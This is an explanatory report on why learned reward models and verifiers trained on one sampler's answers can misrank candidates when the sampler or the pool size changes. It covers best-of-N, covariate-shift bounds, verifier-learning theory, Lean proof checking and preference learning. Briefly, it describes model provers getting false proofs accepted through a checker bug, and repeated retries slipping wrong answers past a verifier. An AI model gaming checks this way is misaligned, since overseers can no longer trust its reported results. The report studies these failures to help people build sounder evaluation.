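# Evaluators trained on one sampler's outputs: why their rankings can fail when the sampler or the number of candidates changes

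## What is a proxy evaluator, and why does it matter where its training answers came from?

A proxy evaluator is a learned model whose scores stand in for the true quality of a language model's answers. True quality means whatever the score ought to track, such as the correctness of a proof or the preference of a careful human reader. Nobody can observe it when a system has to pick one of several answers, so the system relies on the score. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of learning from rewards, treats "reward model", "verifier" and "evaluator" as synonyms. "Judge" usually means a language model that writes out its assessment.

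The simplest way to use such a model is best-of-N selection, which draws N answers to one question, scores each, and returns the one with the highest score. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that related techniques often underlie the "Pro" tiers of commercial chat models, which use extra computation on a query. Developers usually train the evaluator on answers from one language model at one set of sampling settings, but they may then apply it to answers produced in some other way, even though what they know about its accuracy comes from the training answers.

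### How a language model produces an answer

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities. Each token's probability is exp(logit/τ) divided by the sum of that expression over all tokens, where the constant τ is the temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. As *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) explains, higher values flatten the distribution, so improbable tokens are drawn more often, and lower values sharpen it. The system draws a token at random from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it.

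Many systems also truncate, usually with top-p, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to p and discards the rest. The generating model, prompt, temperature, truncation rule and any search procedure together determine which answers appear and how often. This report calls that combination the "sampler". Published settings vary. Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, drew programs at temperature 0.8 and top-p 0.95, while *FUSE* (2026), a method for combining verifiers, defaulted to temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.95. Both choices are ordinary, but a scorer fitted to answers from one set-up would be applied to a different distribution in the other, even with the same generating model.

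The support of a sampler is the set of answers to which it gives probability above zero. In practice it excludes almost nothing, so it does little to separate answers that could have appeared in an evaluator's training data from answers that could not. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that converting logits to probabilities gives every token some positive chance, so without truncation the support contains every finite answer that the generation rules allow, including nonsense. Most of these answers are so improbable that no one will ever see them.

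A more useful notion is the effective support, meaning the answers likely to appear at least once in a given number of draws. If an answer has probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in n independent draws is 1 − (1 − p)^n. This chance is tiny when p is far below 1/n and close to one when p is several times 1/n. Effective support therefore grows with the number of draws, sometimes greatly, even though the sampler stays the same. Wu and colleagues tested a small base model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on a set of hard graph-colouring problems. It answered correctly 12% of the time in a single attempt, and solved every problem when given 2,048 attempts at each.

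### How developers build the evaluator

The usual pipeline starts with a set of prompts and a sampler at fixed settings, here called the *training sampler*. The sampler produces several candidate answers to each prompt, which are then labeled. For mathematics, *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes a typical record, which contains the question, a solution the model wrote, and a 1 if the solution matches the reference or a 0 if it doesn't. Where no reference exists, human annotators or another language model compare two answers and mark the better one.

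The developer then fits the scorer by making a quantity called the loss as small as possible. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard losses. With right-or-wrong labels, the scorer outputs a number r between 0 and 1, and the loss is −log r for a correct answer and −log(1 − r) for a wrong one. With comparisons, the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry loss, −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where r⁺ is the score of the preferred answer, r⁻ is the score of the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it. Finally, the developer uses the fitted scorer to score new candidates, which come from the *test sampler*. Cobbe and colleagues trained an early scorer of this kind for mathematics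 problems in 2021.

Both losses are averages over the training candidates. An answer that the training sampler never produced contributes no term to them, so training doesn't directly correct its score. The scorer can still score that answer, since it accepts any text as input, but it does so by extrapolating from whatever features happened to separate good answers from bad ones in the training data.

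The same is true of process reward models, which are proxy evaluators that score the steps of a solution, either alone or along with the finished answer. Liu and colleagues note that training data for these models must contain a variety of intermediate states, at which the reasoning may branch, succeed or fail, so complete solutions alone are not enough.

### Best-of-N and its two ways of failing

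*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) formally distinguishes the true reward, which the system's designer does not know, from an imperfect reward model, the only one the selection procedure can query. Best-of-N draws N independent answers from the base model, scores each with this proxy, and returns the answer with the highest score. It does not change the language model itself. In Lambert's example, four completions score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so Best-of-N returns the first.

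In *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2025) include both N and the temperature in their definition of best-of-N. They add in a footnote that the score usually comes from a model trained to predict the true reward. They also observe that if the score were the true reward, best-of-N would be equivalent to pass@N, which counts a success whenever at least one of the N answers is correct.

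*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) states that a larger N, the selection size, yields a higher expected reward, but with diminishing returns, and requires more generation. The increase holds by construction for the reward that the selector maximises, because an extra candidate can never lower the maximum. True quality is not guaranteed to improve when it differs from the score.

Best-of-N returns a wrong answer either because the pool contains no correct answer or because the evaluator ranks a wrong answer above a correct one. The first failure depends on coverage, which is how much probability the sampler gives to good answers. If a single draw is correct with probability p, a pool of N draws contains a correct answer with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) keeps this formula separate from the evaluator's error rates, measured by how often it accepts correct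 and wrong candidates.

Some made-up rates show why the separation matters. Suppose one draw in twenty is correct, and the evaluator accepts 90% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones. With 50 draws, the pool contains a correct answer about 92% of the time. But a system that submits an accepted candidate at random is right with probability 0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1), or about 32%. More draws raise coverage to nearly 100% but don't change the 32%. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the general point that more samples make a useful candidate more likely to appear but no easier to recognise.

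Both failures occur in practice. Galanti and colleagues selected programs by running tests on them rather than using a learned scorer, but their diagnosis also applies to learned scorers. When a model had to write its own tests, results on the coding benchmark BigCodeBench suffered mainly because the tests could not tell correct programs from incorrect ones. On LiveCodeBench, another coding benchmark, correct programs were also missing from the pool even after many attempts. In formal geometry, *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) measured the gap between having a correct answer among the candidates and selecting it. On problems outside the training distribution, the gap widened from 22.45 to 30.94 percentage points as the number of samples rose from 8 to 16. This means that the pool improved faster than the selection from it, which can happen without the selected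 answers getting worse.

A perfect checker would remove the second failure, and a few domains come close to having one. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) lists code with a test suite, proofs with a proof assistant, and numeric answers with an answer key, but warns that a wrong program can still pass a finite set of tests. In other domains, the selector has to use a proxy.

### Three answers to one prompt

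The table illustrates the second failure with made-up numbers. The prompt has exactly three possible answers, each one token long.

| Answer | Probability of a draw | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.700 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| b | 0.299 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| c | 0.001 | 0 | 1.0 |

Answer c never appeared in the training draws. If the developer drew 100 training answers, the probability of missing c would be 0.999^100, or about 90%. The scorer learned the values of a and b exactly, but its score for c is pure extrapolation.

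This evaluator is excellent by the ordinary standard, since its score is exactly right on 99.9% of draws. A check on 300 fresh draws would find no errors about three times in four. But it ranks c, the worst answer, first, so best-of-N will return c whenever c is in the pool. A pool of ten draws contains b, the best answer, 97% of the time, so poor coverage doesn't explain the problem.

Here an answer counts as "likely to appear" when its chance of turning up at least once exceeds one half. The effective support then contains only a at one draw, a and b from two draws, and all three answers from 693 draws, although the support contains all three at any number of draws.

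The scorer could just as easily have extrapolated to a score of 0.1 for c, and then no selection size would do any harm. The figure of 99.9% barely distinguishes the two cases, because with a score of 0.1 the evaluator would still be slightly wrong about c, on the same one draw in a thousand.

One-token answers make the example simpler than real cases. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews the missing mass, the probability that a new draw is absent from the training sample. The Good–Turing method estimates it as the fraction of training draws that occur exactly once. For page-long solutions, almost every draw occurs once, so the estimate is close to one and almost every answer the evaluator scores is new to it. Some evaluators still work, so novelty alone can't explain why others fail. An evaluator's reliability on a new answer depends on whether that answer resembles the training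 answers in the respects the scorer relies on. In a realistic setting, c is better understood as a rare *kind* of answer, such as a fluent derivation with an error that the training sampler hardly ever made.

### What can change between training and use

Changing the selection size does not change the sampler. Increasing it from four draws to a thousand only enlarges the effective support, but in the example that is enough to include c.

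Temperature and truncation change the probabilities themselves, and developers have good reason to change them. Chow and colleagues searched for the best temperature and N for each problem in a mathematics benchmark, using the small model Gemma 2B. On easy problems, a low temperature worked well with almost any N. Harder problems needed a higher temperature and more samples. Someone tuning a system for hard problems is therefore likely to move both settings away from those used to produce the evaluator's training data.

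In a search procedure, the evaluator's errors affect which answers the system generates, as well as which of them it returns. In beam search, for example, the system uses the evaluator to score partial solutions, keeps the few with the highest scores, extends those and scores again.

Last, a different model may write the candidates, either a rival's model or a later version of the same one. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) uses the probability that a candidate is correct given its score, which it derives from the joint behaviour of the evaluators and the generator. A score of 0.9 can therefore correspond to different probabilities of correctness for the old and new models' answers, even if the scorer is unchanged. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) argues that as a model improves, its answers become closer in quality and so harder to rank, and that an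 evaluator trained on earlier answers may give weaker signals on current ones. So it updates the evaluator and the model together. *V1* (2026) likewise trains its verifier on the current model's newly written solutions. Most evaluators are not updated this way, and Liu and colleagues conclude from their survey that many, especially those that output only a score, still lose accuracy when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning shifts.

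## What does a guarantee on sampled candidates promise, and what would a stronger one cost?

A claim about an evaluator's accuracy may apply to one sampler's answers on average, to every answer that sampler could produce, or to every answer anyone could write. Developers routinely test only the first. To compare the three for a fixed prompt, let p(y) be the probability that the training sampler produces answer y, v(y) the true quality of y, and s(y) its proxy score.

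### Average, ordering and universal guarantees

An average guarantee bounds the expected error over draws from the training sampler. Huang and colleagues define a reward model's quality as the mean of (s(y) − v(y))² when y comes from the base model, and call this arguably the most common formulation. Training reduces this error, and a test on fresh draws estimates it.

An ordering guarantee requires s(y) > s(y′) whenever v(y) > v(y′) for every two answers y and y′ that the training sampler can produce, rather than on average. How likely the sampler is to produce each answer doesn't matter, as long as the probability is above zero. An evaluator that met this standard would always pick the best answer from a pool of any size, even under a different sampler, provided that the training sampler could also produce all of the new sampler's possible answers. Preference data can deliver such a guarantee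 only under ideal conditions, such as unlimited comparisons. A sampler without truncation can produce nearly any answer, so the guarantee would have to cover nearly all possible answers.

A universal guarantee covers every possible answer, including answers that have zero probability under the training sampler, so it holds whichever sampler is used.

The evaluator in the three-answer example has a good guarantee on average error but none on ordering. Its only error is the score of 1 for the worthless c, so its mean squared error is 0.001 × 1² = 0.001. But that error puts two of the three pairs in the wrong order. A test on sampled pairs would hardly reveal this, because two independent draws give different answers about 42% of the time, and the evaluator orders 99.5% of those pairs correctly.

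An evaluator can also rank candidates perfectly and still have a large mean squared error. Adding ten points to every score of a perfect evaluator raises its mean squared error from 0 to 100, but best-of-N selects the same candidate because it depends only on the order of the scores.

A small average error guarantees the correct order for pairs of answers that are both sampled often enough and differ enough in quality. Suppose y is better than y′ by a gap Δ, but the evaluator scores y′ at least as high. Then the sizes of the two scoring errors add up to at least Δ, so their squares add up to at least Δ²/2. If the rarer of the two answers has probability m, these errors contribute at least mΔ²/2 to the mean squared error. An evaluator with mean squared error ε² can therefore misorder the pair only if m is at most 2ε²/Δ².

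For a and b, the gap is 0.3 and the threshold is about 0.022. Both answers are far more probable than that, so the average guarantee is enough to ensure that they are ranked correctly. For b and c, the gap is 0.8 and the threshold is about 0.003. The probability of c is only 0.001, so the average guarantee doesn't ensure their order. With page-long solutions, almost every individual answer falls below the threshold. If the evaluator still ranks them correctly, it must be because of patterns that many answers share.

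### Two truths behind one training set

A better training method can't close this gap without further assumptions. Suppose the training sampler never produces c because its truncation rule excludes it, and imagine two worlds that differ only in the value of c, which is worthless in one (v(c) = 0) and perfect in the other (v(c) = 1). The training set contains only the sampler's answers and their labels, so every possible training set has the same probability in both worlds. Any method that turns a training set into a scorer must therefore produce the same scorers, with the same frequencies, in both. Whatever score it gives c will be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of the worlds, and whichever way it ranks b and c, that ranking will be wrong in one of them.

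Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, and it arises wherever people infer a hidden function from limited data. Inverse reinforcement learning, for example, tries to recover a reward function from an expert's behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that no estimator can distinguish two reward functions that lead to the same distribution of data. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) proves a related result for models that learn from an automatic checker's rewards. It constructs two models that earn the same maximal reward in training but differ on an answer format that training never included. The result holds for any optimisation algorithm because it concerns the training objective.

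If the sampler doesn't truncate, c has some positive probability, so enough data would tell the two worlds apart, but this may take many draws. At its original probability of 0.001, c is missing from 100 training draws about 90% of the time, and the learner then has no evidence about which world it is in. No method can guarantee naming the right world more than about 55% of the time in both worlds. With 1,000 draws, the limit rises to about 82%.

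Noisy labels lower these figures. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) considers two candidate functions whose root-mean-square difference over the training distribution is at most d, observed through Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. It proves that no test on n examples can pick the true function with probability above Φ(d√n / 2σ) in both cases, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The two worlds in the example differ by 1 on an answer with probability 0.001, so d is about 0.032. With 1,000 draws and σ = 1, the limit is 69%. The limit also applies to cross-validation and held-out loss, because they use only data from the training distribution.

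### What the appeal to shared features assumes

A counterargument is that evaluators generalise through features that old and new answers share. For example, a scorer that has learned to detect a dropped minus sign can penalise one in an unfamiliar derivation.

This is a serious reply because it supplies an assumption that the two-worlds argument left out. If an answer's true quality depends only on certain features of the answer, in a way that the model can represent, then one of the two worlds may be ruled out before any data are collected.

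Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, give the reply a strong mathematical form. Covariate shift means that the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between input and label stays the same. That fits this problem reasonably well, because the correctness of a solution doesn't depend on which model wrote it. They assume a well-specified model, which has a fixed number of parameters and reproduces the true relation exactly at some setting of them. Maximum likelihood picks the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. Under their conditions, maximum likelihood on the training data alone does as well on the new distribution as any method could, up to a constant factor. Its excess loss there shrinks in proportion to Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n, where n is the number of training examples. The Fisher information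 matrices I_S and I_T measure how precisely data from the training and test distributions, respectively, determine the parameters.

With a single feature x and an expected label that is a constant multiple of x, the trace in the formula is the mean of x² among the new answers divided by its mean among the training answers. If feature values are ten times as large in the new answers, the developer needs a hundred times as many training examples to reach the same loss. The number of examples needed stays finite even if every new answer had probability zero in training.

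It becomes infinite when a feature was absent from all the training answers, for instance because the training sampler never produced a certain kind of mistake. I_S then has no inverse, and the data can't be used to estimate how heavily that mistake should count.

Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are expressive enough to be approximately well specified. But expressiveness also weakens the reply, because their main theorem assumes that the training loss has a unique minimum, though they can relax this condition. A network flexible enough to represent both of the worlds above has at least two minima that the training data can't separate. If the model is misspecified, they show that plain maximum likelihood is no longer the best choice. They analyse an alternative that weights each example by the ratio of its probability under the new distribution to its probability under the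 training distribution, and their guarantee for it requires that ratio to be bounded.

Experiments by Aguilar and colleagues show how much can depend on the choice of features. They trained two identical networks on values of sin x for x between −π and π, giving one network x itself and the other sin x and cos x. Both had errors of about 0.3% on the training range. Between π and 3π, the network given x was off by 156%, and the other by 0.3%. But a degree-nine polynomial agrees with the sine to within about 1% on the training range, and when Aguilar and colleagues scored the network given sin x and cos x against that polynomial instead, it was off by 99.8%. The sine and cosine features helped because they suited the true function, which data from the training range alone did little to identify.

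Good features weren't sufficient either. On a power law, linear regression with logarithmic inputs and outputs was off by 3.2% outside the training range, while a neural network with the same inputs and outputs was off by 83%. Aguilar and colleagues conclude that extrapolation needs the right representation, a model class that can express the target in that representation, and training data that cover it well enough.

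Nobody knows the right representation for the quality of a proof or an essay. For an evaluator, the assumption is roughly that whatever distinguished bad answers from good ones in the training data will also do so elsewhere. That is plausible for arithmetic slips and much less so for tone or formatting. A developer who relies on it needs evidence from the new sampler, because a high score on the old one is expected whether or not the assumption holds.

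### Carrying an average error over to a new sampler

Without any assumption about features, a developer can still transfer the average guarantee, provided that the new sampler doesn't differ too much from the old. Let q be the test sampler and let e(y) = (s(y) − v(y))² be the squared error on answer y. Then

E_q[e] = Σ q(y) e(y) = Σ p(y) · (q(y)/p(y)) · e(y) ≤ M · E_p[e],

where M is the largest density ratio q(y)/p(y). The step that multiplies and divides by p is the change-of-measure identity, which *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) states for general distributions. The sampler changes how often each answer appears, while the score and the true quality of each answer stay as they were.

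For the three answers, suppose that the test sampler has probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

| Answer | p | q | q/p | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.700 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0 |
| b | 0.299 | 0.4 | 1.34 | 0 |
| c | 0.001 | 0.1 | 100 | 1 |

The mean squared error is 0.001 under p and 0.1 under q. The bound gives 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, which is exact here because all the error is on the answer with the largest ratio. If the same average error of 0.001 had come from a instead, switching from p to q would have reduced it to about 0.0007. The bound would still be 0.1, because it covers the worst case over all the ways the errors could be distributed among the answers to give that average.

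If p(c) were zero, the ratio would not be finite and there would be no bound. As in the two-worlds argument, the error on c could be anything without changing the average under p.

Even without truncation, a modest but systematic difference between samplers can make the bound too large to be useful for long answers, though it remains finite. The ratio for an answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the test sampler makes each token of some 200-token answer 5% more probable than the training sampler did, the ratio for that answer is 1.05^200, or about 17,000. Multiplying this by an average error of 0.001 gives a limit of 17 on a squared error that can't exceed 1 when scores and true quality both lie between 0 and 1. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) observes that ratios with no upper limit are quite common, and that existing results on estimating the ratio which assume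 a limit don't cover even simple unbounded cases.

A less demanding version of the bound uses an average ratio instead of the largest one. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mean absolute error under q is at most √(C · ε²), where ε² is the mean squared error under p and C is the average of q(y)/p(y) over draws from q. In the example, C is about 10.9, so the bound is 0.104, while the actual mean absolute error is 0.1. Huang and colleagues use C to measure coverage, where q is a policy one would like to match, such as one that mostly gives excellent answers.

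They also prove that this dependence on C is unavoidable for any method that works by sampling answers and querying the proxy. For any such method, and any C from 16 up to the largest value the base model allows, there is a true reward, a proxy within the stated average error, and a policy with coverage value at most C such that the method falls short of that policy by at least a quarter of √(C · ε²). With ε² = 0.001 and C = 100, this is a loss of at least about 0.08. The average error is therefore not enough to judge how well selection will work without also knowing how well the sampler covers the good answers. The answers that best-of-N returns also follow a different distribution from p, under which an answer can be up to N times as likely.

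One could estimate the error under q from the old labelled data by weighting each training answer by its density ratio. This estimate is right on average, but it has a high variance when the ratios are unbounded, according to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026). In the example, 100 training draws miss c about 90% of the time, and the weighted estimate of the error is then 0. Otherwise it is 1 or more. The true error is 0.1.

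### Verifiers that must withstand retries

The bounds so far treat the new sampler as given, but sometimes it is a result of the evaluator's own verdicts. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) study this case in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* for verifiers that check a solution step by step. They calculate how much training data is needed for guarantees of different strengths.

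Their verifier receives a problem and a sequence of reasoning steps, called a trace, and judges whether the latest step is legitimate given the earlier ones. Running it on each prefix of the trace in turn locates the first fault. The learner chooses from a class H of possible verifiers, and the main results assume that some member of H is perfect, a condition called realizability. The "PAC" in the guarantees' names stands for "probably approximately correct," which means that with probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample, the learned verifier fails on at most a fraction ε of cases.

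In simple verification (SVPAC), the cases are traces. The learner receives random traces from a fixed distribution D over problems and solutions, with the first faulty step marked, and must judge new traces from D correctly. It can output any verifier that agrees with all the training examples. A verifier with error above ε agrees with all m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, and summing this probability over the class H shows that (log|H| + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough. With ε = δ = 0.01, that is about 1,150 examples for a class of a thousand verifiers and about 1,840 for a class of a million.

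This is an average guarantee over D, and retrying voids it in two ways. Suppose a model submits a solution, learns that step 4 is wrong, replaces step 4 and resubmits until the verifier accepts. First, repetition alone raises the chance of a false acceptance. If the model can't solve the problem and the verifier wrongly accepts 1% of its failed attempts, then 100 independent attempts get a wrong solution through with probability 63%. Second, the revised solutions no longer come from D. They are near-copies of rejected traces, changed at the step the verifier marked wrong, and such traces may be very rare in D. Balcan and colleagues note that the verifier's feedback may itself cause this shift.

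Their stronger goal, trustable verification (TVPAC), requires the verifier to accept every correct trace and reject every faulty one on all but a fraction ε of new problems, regardless of where the traces came from. This requires richer training data. For each training problem, a "gold standard" reasoner supplies all the correct traces, of which there are at most k, and the set of possible steps must be finite. The learner arranges the correct traces in a tree with the problem at the root, then adds every single step that leaves the tree as a negative example. Any faulty trace must leave the tree somewhere, and the point where it first leaves is among the negative examples, so a verifier that classifies the tree and these examples correctly can judge every trace for that problem correctly.

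The number of training problems required is again (log|H| + log(1/δ))/ε. Robustness to the source of the trace therefore requires no additional training problems, but the developer must know every correct solution to each one. This is realistic for a solver that follows a fixed rule and so produces one canonical solution, but not for a mathematics problem with many valid proofs, where the verifier would have to reject legitimate proofs missing from the gold standard.

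The third goal, γ-TVPAC, is for problems with many correct solutions. The learner sees one random correct trace per training problem and no faulty ones. On most new problems it must still reject every faulty trace, but it only has to accept a fraction γ of the correct ones. Balcan and colleagues' algorithm keeps every verifier in H that accepts all the training traces, and accepts a new trace only if they all accept it. Since the perfect verifier is among them, the algorithm never accepts a faulty trace.

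| Goal | One training example | What the verifier must do | Examples needed for a finite class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVPAC | A random trace, with its first fault marked | Judge most traces from D correctly | About the logarithm of the class size |
| TVPAC | A random problem with all its correct traces | Judge every trace correctly, on most problems | About the logarithm of the class size |
| γ-TVPAC | A random problem with one random correct trace | Reject every faulty trace and accept a share γ of correct ones, on most problems | About the class size |

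The difference in the last column is very large. With γ = 0.9 and the same ε and δ as before, the bound for γ-TVPAC is about 700,000 examples for a thousand verifiers and about 700 million for a million. A network with d parameters of 16 bits each has up to 2^(16d) settings. The logarithm of that number is proportional to d, and developers could consider collecting that many examples, but no data set could be as large as the number itself, even for ten parameters.

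A better algorithm could not avoid this requirement in general. Balcan and colleagues construct a class in which the possible traces for one problem are divided into |H| blocks, and each verifier rejects exactly one block. One unknown block is faulty. A correct training trace rules out only its own block, so after |H|/4 traces, at least three quarters of the blocks could still be faulty. If the learner accepts half of the correct traces, it must accept some from blocks it has never seen, and with probability at least one third it accepts a faulty trace.

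If the class has some structure, the number of examples needed can again grow with the logarithm of the number of verifiers. Suppose there are m possible axioms and each verifier allows a different subset of them, which makes 2^m verifiers. A correct trace shows directly that each axiom it uses is allowed, and about m examples suffice. This works because the class is closed under intersection, meaning that for any two verifiers in the class, it also contains the one that accepts only what both accept. It is unknown whether trained neural verifiers have anything like this structure. When no verifier in H is perfect, Balcan and colleagues can guarantee for SVPAC and TVPAC only an error within ε of that of the best verifier in H, and the number of examples needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

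A follow-up paper, *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026), shows that much of the difficulty comes from requiring zero wrong acceptances. In its setting, the traces may arrive in any order, even in response to the verifier's earlier verdicts, and an expert reveals the first faulty step after each verdict. If wrong acceptances and wrong rejections count equally, a learner can keep its total number of mistakes to about log|H|. If it may never accept a faulty trace, some classes force |H| − 1 mistakes, which is 999,999 for a class of a million. Allowing one wrong acceptance lowers the worst case for any class of that size to at most 1,413 mistakes, by the paper's inequality, and to one mistake for the particular class used in its lower bound. For most uses, a developer would probably allow one wrong acceptance to get that reduction.

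This result requires the expert's feedback during learning. Balcan and colleagues compare learning from that feedback with training on recorded exchanges between a generator and an expert verifier. Training on the recordings can increase the rate of wrong acceptances by a factor proportional to the class's VC dimension, a measure of its capacity. In their construction, one wrong rejection by the learned verifier sends the generator down a path containing a hidden faulty step. The recordings contain almost no examples of that path because the expert never made the wrong rejection.

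The TVPAC guarantee for trustable verifiers still holds when a new generator, temperature or search procedure changes the traces, but it requires problems from the training distribution, so a move from school algebra to olympiad geometry could void it. The change-of-measure bound applies here too, with problems in place of answers. If a verifier fails on 1% of problems from the training distribution, and a new distribution makes some of them up to 20 times as frequent, it may fail on as many as 20% of the new set.

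### Formal proof checkers

A universal guarantee exists for one kind of untrained evaluator, the proof checker. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, a small program called the kernel checks each inference against fixed logical rules. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) describes the kernel as the smallest and most trusted part of the system, and says that this trust depends on the kernel being implemented correctly. Because the kernel isn't trained on sampled answers, its reliability doesn't depend on which sampler produced a proof. A correct kernel will reject every invalid proof, even if a model submits a million attempts, each in response to the last error message.

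This lets people accept proofs that nobody has read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, found with help from the AI model Claude and written in roughly 17 million lines of Lean code. The non-profit that develops Lean ran its checker on the code and declared "full confidence" in the proof. A learned verifier that makes one error per million steps could not justify that confidence in a proof this long.

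Balcan and colleagues turned to learned verifiers partly because, in 2025, they judged that language models weren't good enough to solve complex problems formally. That reason has weakened quickly. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), AI agents helped write machine-checked proofs about xv6, a small operating system, over 102 days. The researchers didn't inspect the proofs, but they had to plan the work in detail and help design the specifications, and their prompts were about three times as long as the paper.

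One condition of the guarantee is that the checker has no bugs. Lean (2026) fixed an error in its kernel on 22 July that could let a false theorem pass, and another six days later. Checking a proof with several independent kernels reduces the risk, because a bug in one is unlikely to be in another, and Lean lists kernels written in C++, Rust and Lean itself. Some risk remains, since someone could write a proof that exploits a different bug in each. Bugs in the software around the kernel can also let false proofs through. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) traces at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to a bug outside the kernel, since fixed, and predicts that provers will exploit any loophole that raises their reward.

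The other condition is that the formal statement expresses what people wanted to know. The xv6 researchers stress that they proved one precise theorem, not that the system is free of bugs. If a proof is written in ordinary language, a person or program must first translate it into formal terms. When a language model does the translating, the result again depends on a learned component that can make mistakes. Many requests, such as one for a fair summary, have no formal statement.

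## How do the training candidates shape the ranking that is learned?

When a request has no formal statement, developers usually train the evaluator on comparisons between sampled answers. The sampler determines which answers a judge compares and how often, so it affects the learned scores even when the judge makes no mistakes.

### Learning scores from comparisons

The Bradley–Terry loss comes from a model of how judges choose, in which each answer y to a prompt has a score r(y) and a judge prefers y to y′ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)). If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if y scores 1.1 higher, it is about 75%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the training as logistic regression on score differences. Because the loss compares answers only within a prompt, a score of 3 on one prompt and 2 on another doesn't show that the first answer is better.

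If judges compare only a and b, and prefer b in a fraction w of cases, the loss is lowest when the margin r(b) − r(a) equals log(w/(1 − w)). With more answers, the scorer must fit all the pairs at once, which may be impossible. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the expected loss is a constant plus an average of the mismatch between actual and predicted preference probabilities, with each pair weighted by its frequency in the training data. If some set of scores fits every pair exactly, these weights don't affect the learned scores given unlimited data. Otherwise the scorer fits rare pairs less accurately in order to fit common ones better.

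When preferences are circular, changing the sampler can reverse the order of two answers in the learned ranking. Suppose judges prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x, each two times in three. If the sampler produces all three equally often, the best-fitting scores are equal. If z is rare, and x and y are equally common, x scores about 0.69 above y. If x is rare instead, y scores above x. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) point out in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that, even with unlimited data, the learned reward depends on the model that generated the answers. They train a model that reads both answers and predicts the preference directly, which makes it less sensitive to the sampler. Selecting from a large pool then requires many pairwise comparisons instead of one score per answer.

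Pukdee and colleagues used artificial data to measure how prediction error changes when preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model. Going from 128 to 131,072 comparisons cut the average error in the predicted preference probabilities from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the preferences followed the model, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points when they didn't.

### What a scorer learns from best-of-N pairs

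A common way to build comparisons is to draw a pool of N answers from the training sampler, ask a judge to pick the best, and pair this "chosen" answer with a "rejected" one. In this section, N always means this pool size, or the training N. It is independent of the selection size, so a developer could train on pools of four and select from a thousand answers.

The same three researchers work out what such pairs teach a scorer. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, assume a perfect labeller, a finite set of possible answers, and no ties in quality. Let F(y) be the probability that one draw is no better than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it is strictly worse. The difference between them is p(y), the probability of y itself. Answer y is the best of N draws if all N are no better than y but not all are strictly worse, so

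P_best(y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N.

Suppose that the rejected answer is a separate, independent draw from the same sampler. When the chosen and rejected answers are independent, some set of scores always fits the preference probabilities exactly. Each answer's score is the logarithm of its probability of being drawn as the chosen answer divided by its probability of being drawn as the rejected one. In this case

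r(y) = log [P_best(y) / p(y)] + a constant for the prompt.

The learned reward therefore measures how much more often y appears among the best-of-N answers than among single draws. It follows the true ranking because P_best(y)/p(y) equals

F^(N−1) + F^(N−2)·F⁻ + … + (F⁻)^(N−1).

A better answer has a higher F and a higher F⁻, so its sum is larger. At N = 2 the sum is F + F⁻.

This proof divides by p(y), so it applies only to answers with non-zero probability. If the training sampler can't produce y, the ratio is 0/0 and the reward is undefined.

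In the three-answer example, b is the best answer, a is second and c is worthless. A perfect labeller gives these values:

| Answer | p | F⁻ | F | P_best, N = 2 | P_best, N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.299 | 0.701 | 1 | 0.509 | 0.942 |
| a | 0.700 | 0.001 | 0.701 | 0.491 | 0.058 |
| c | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻²⁴ |

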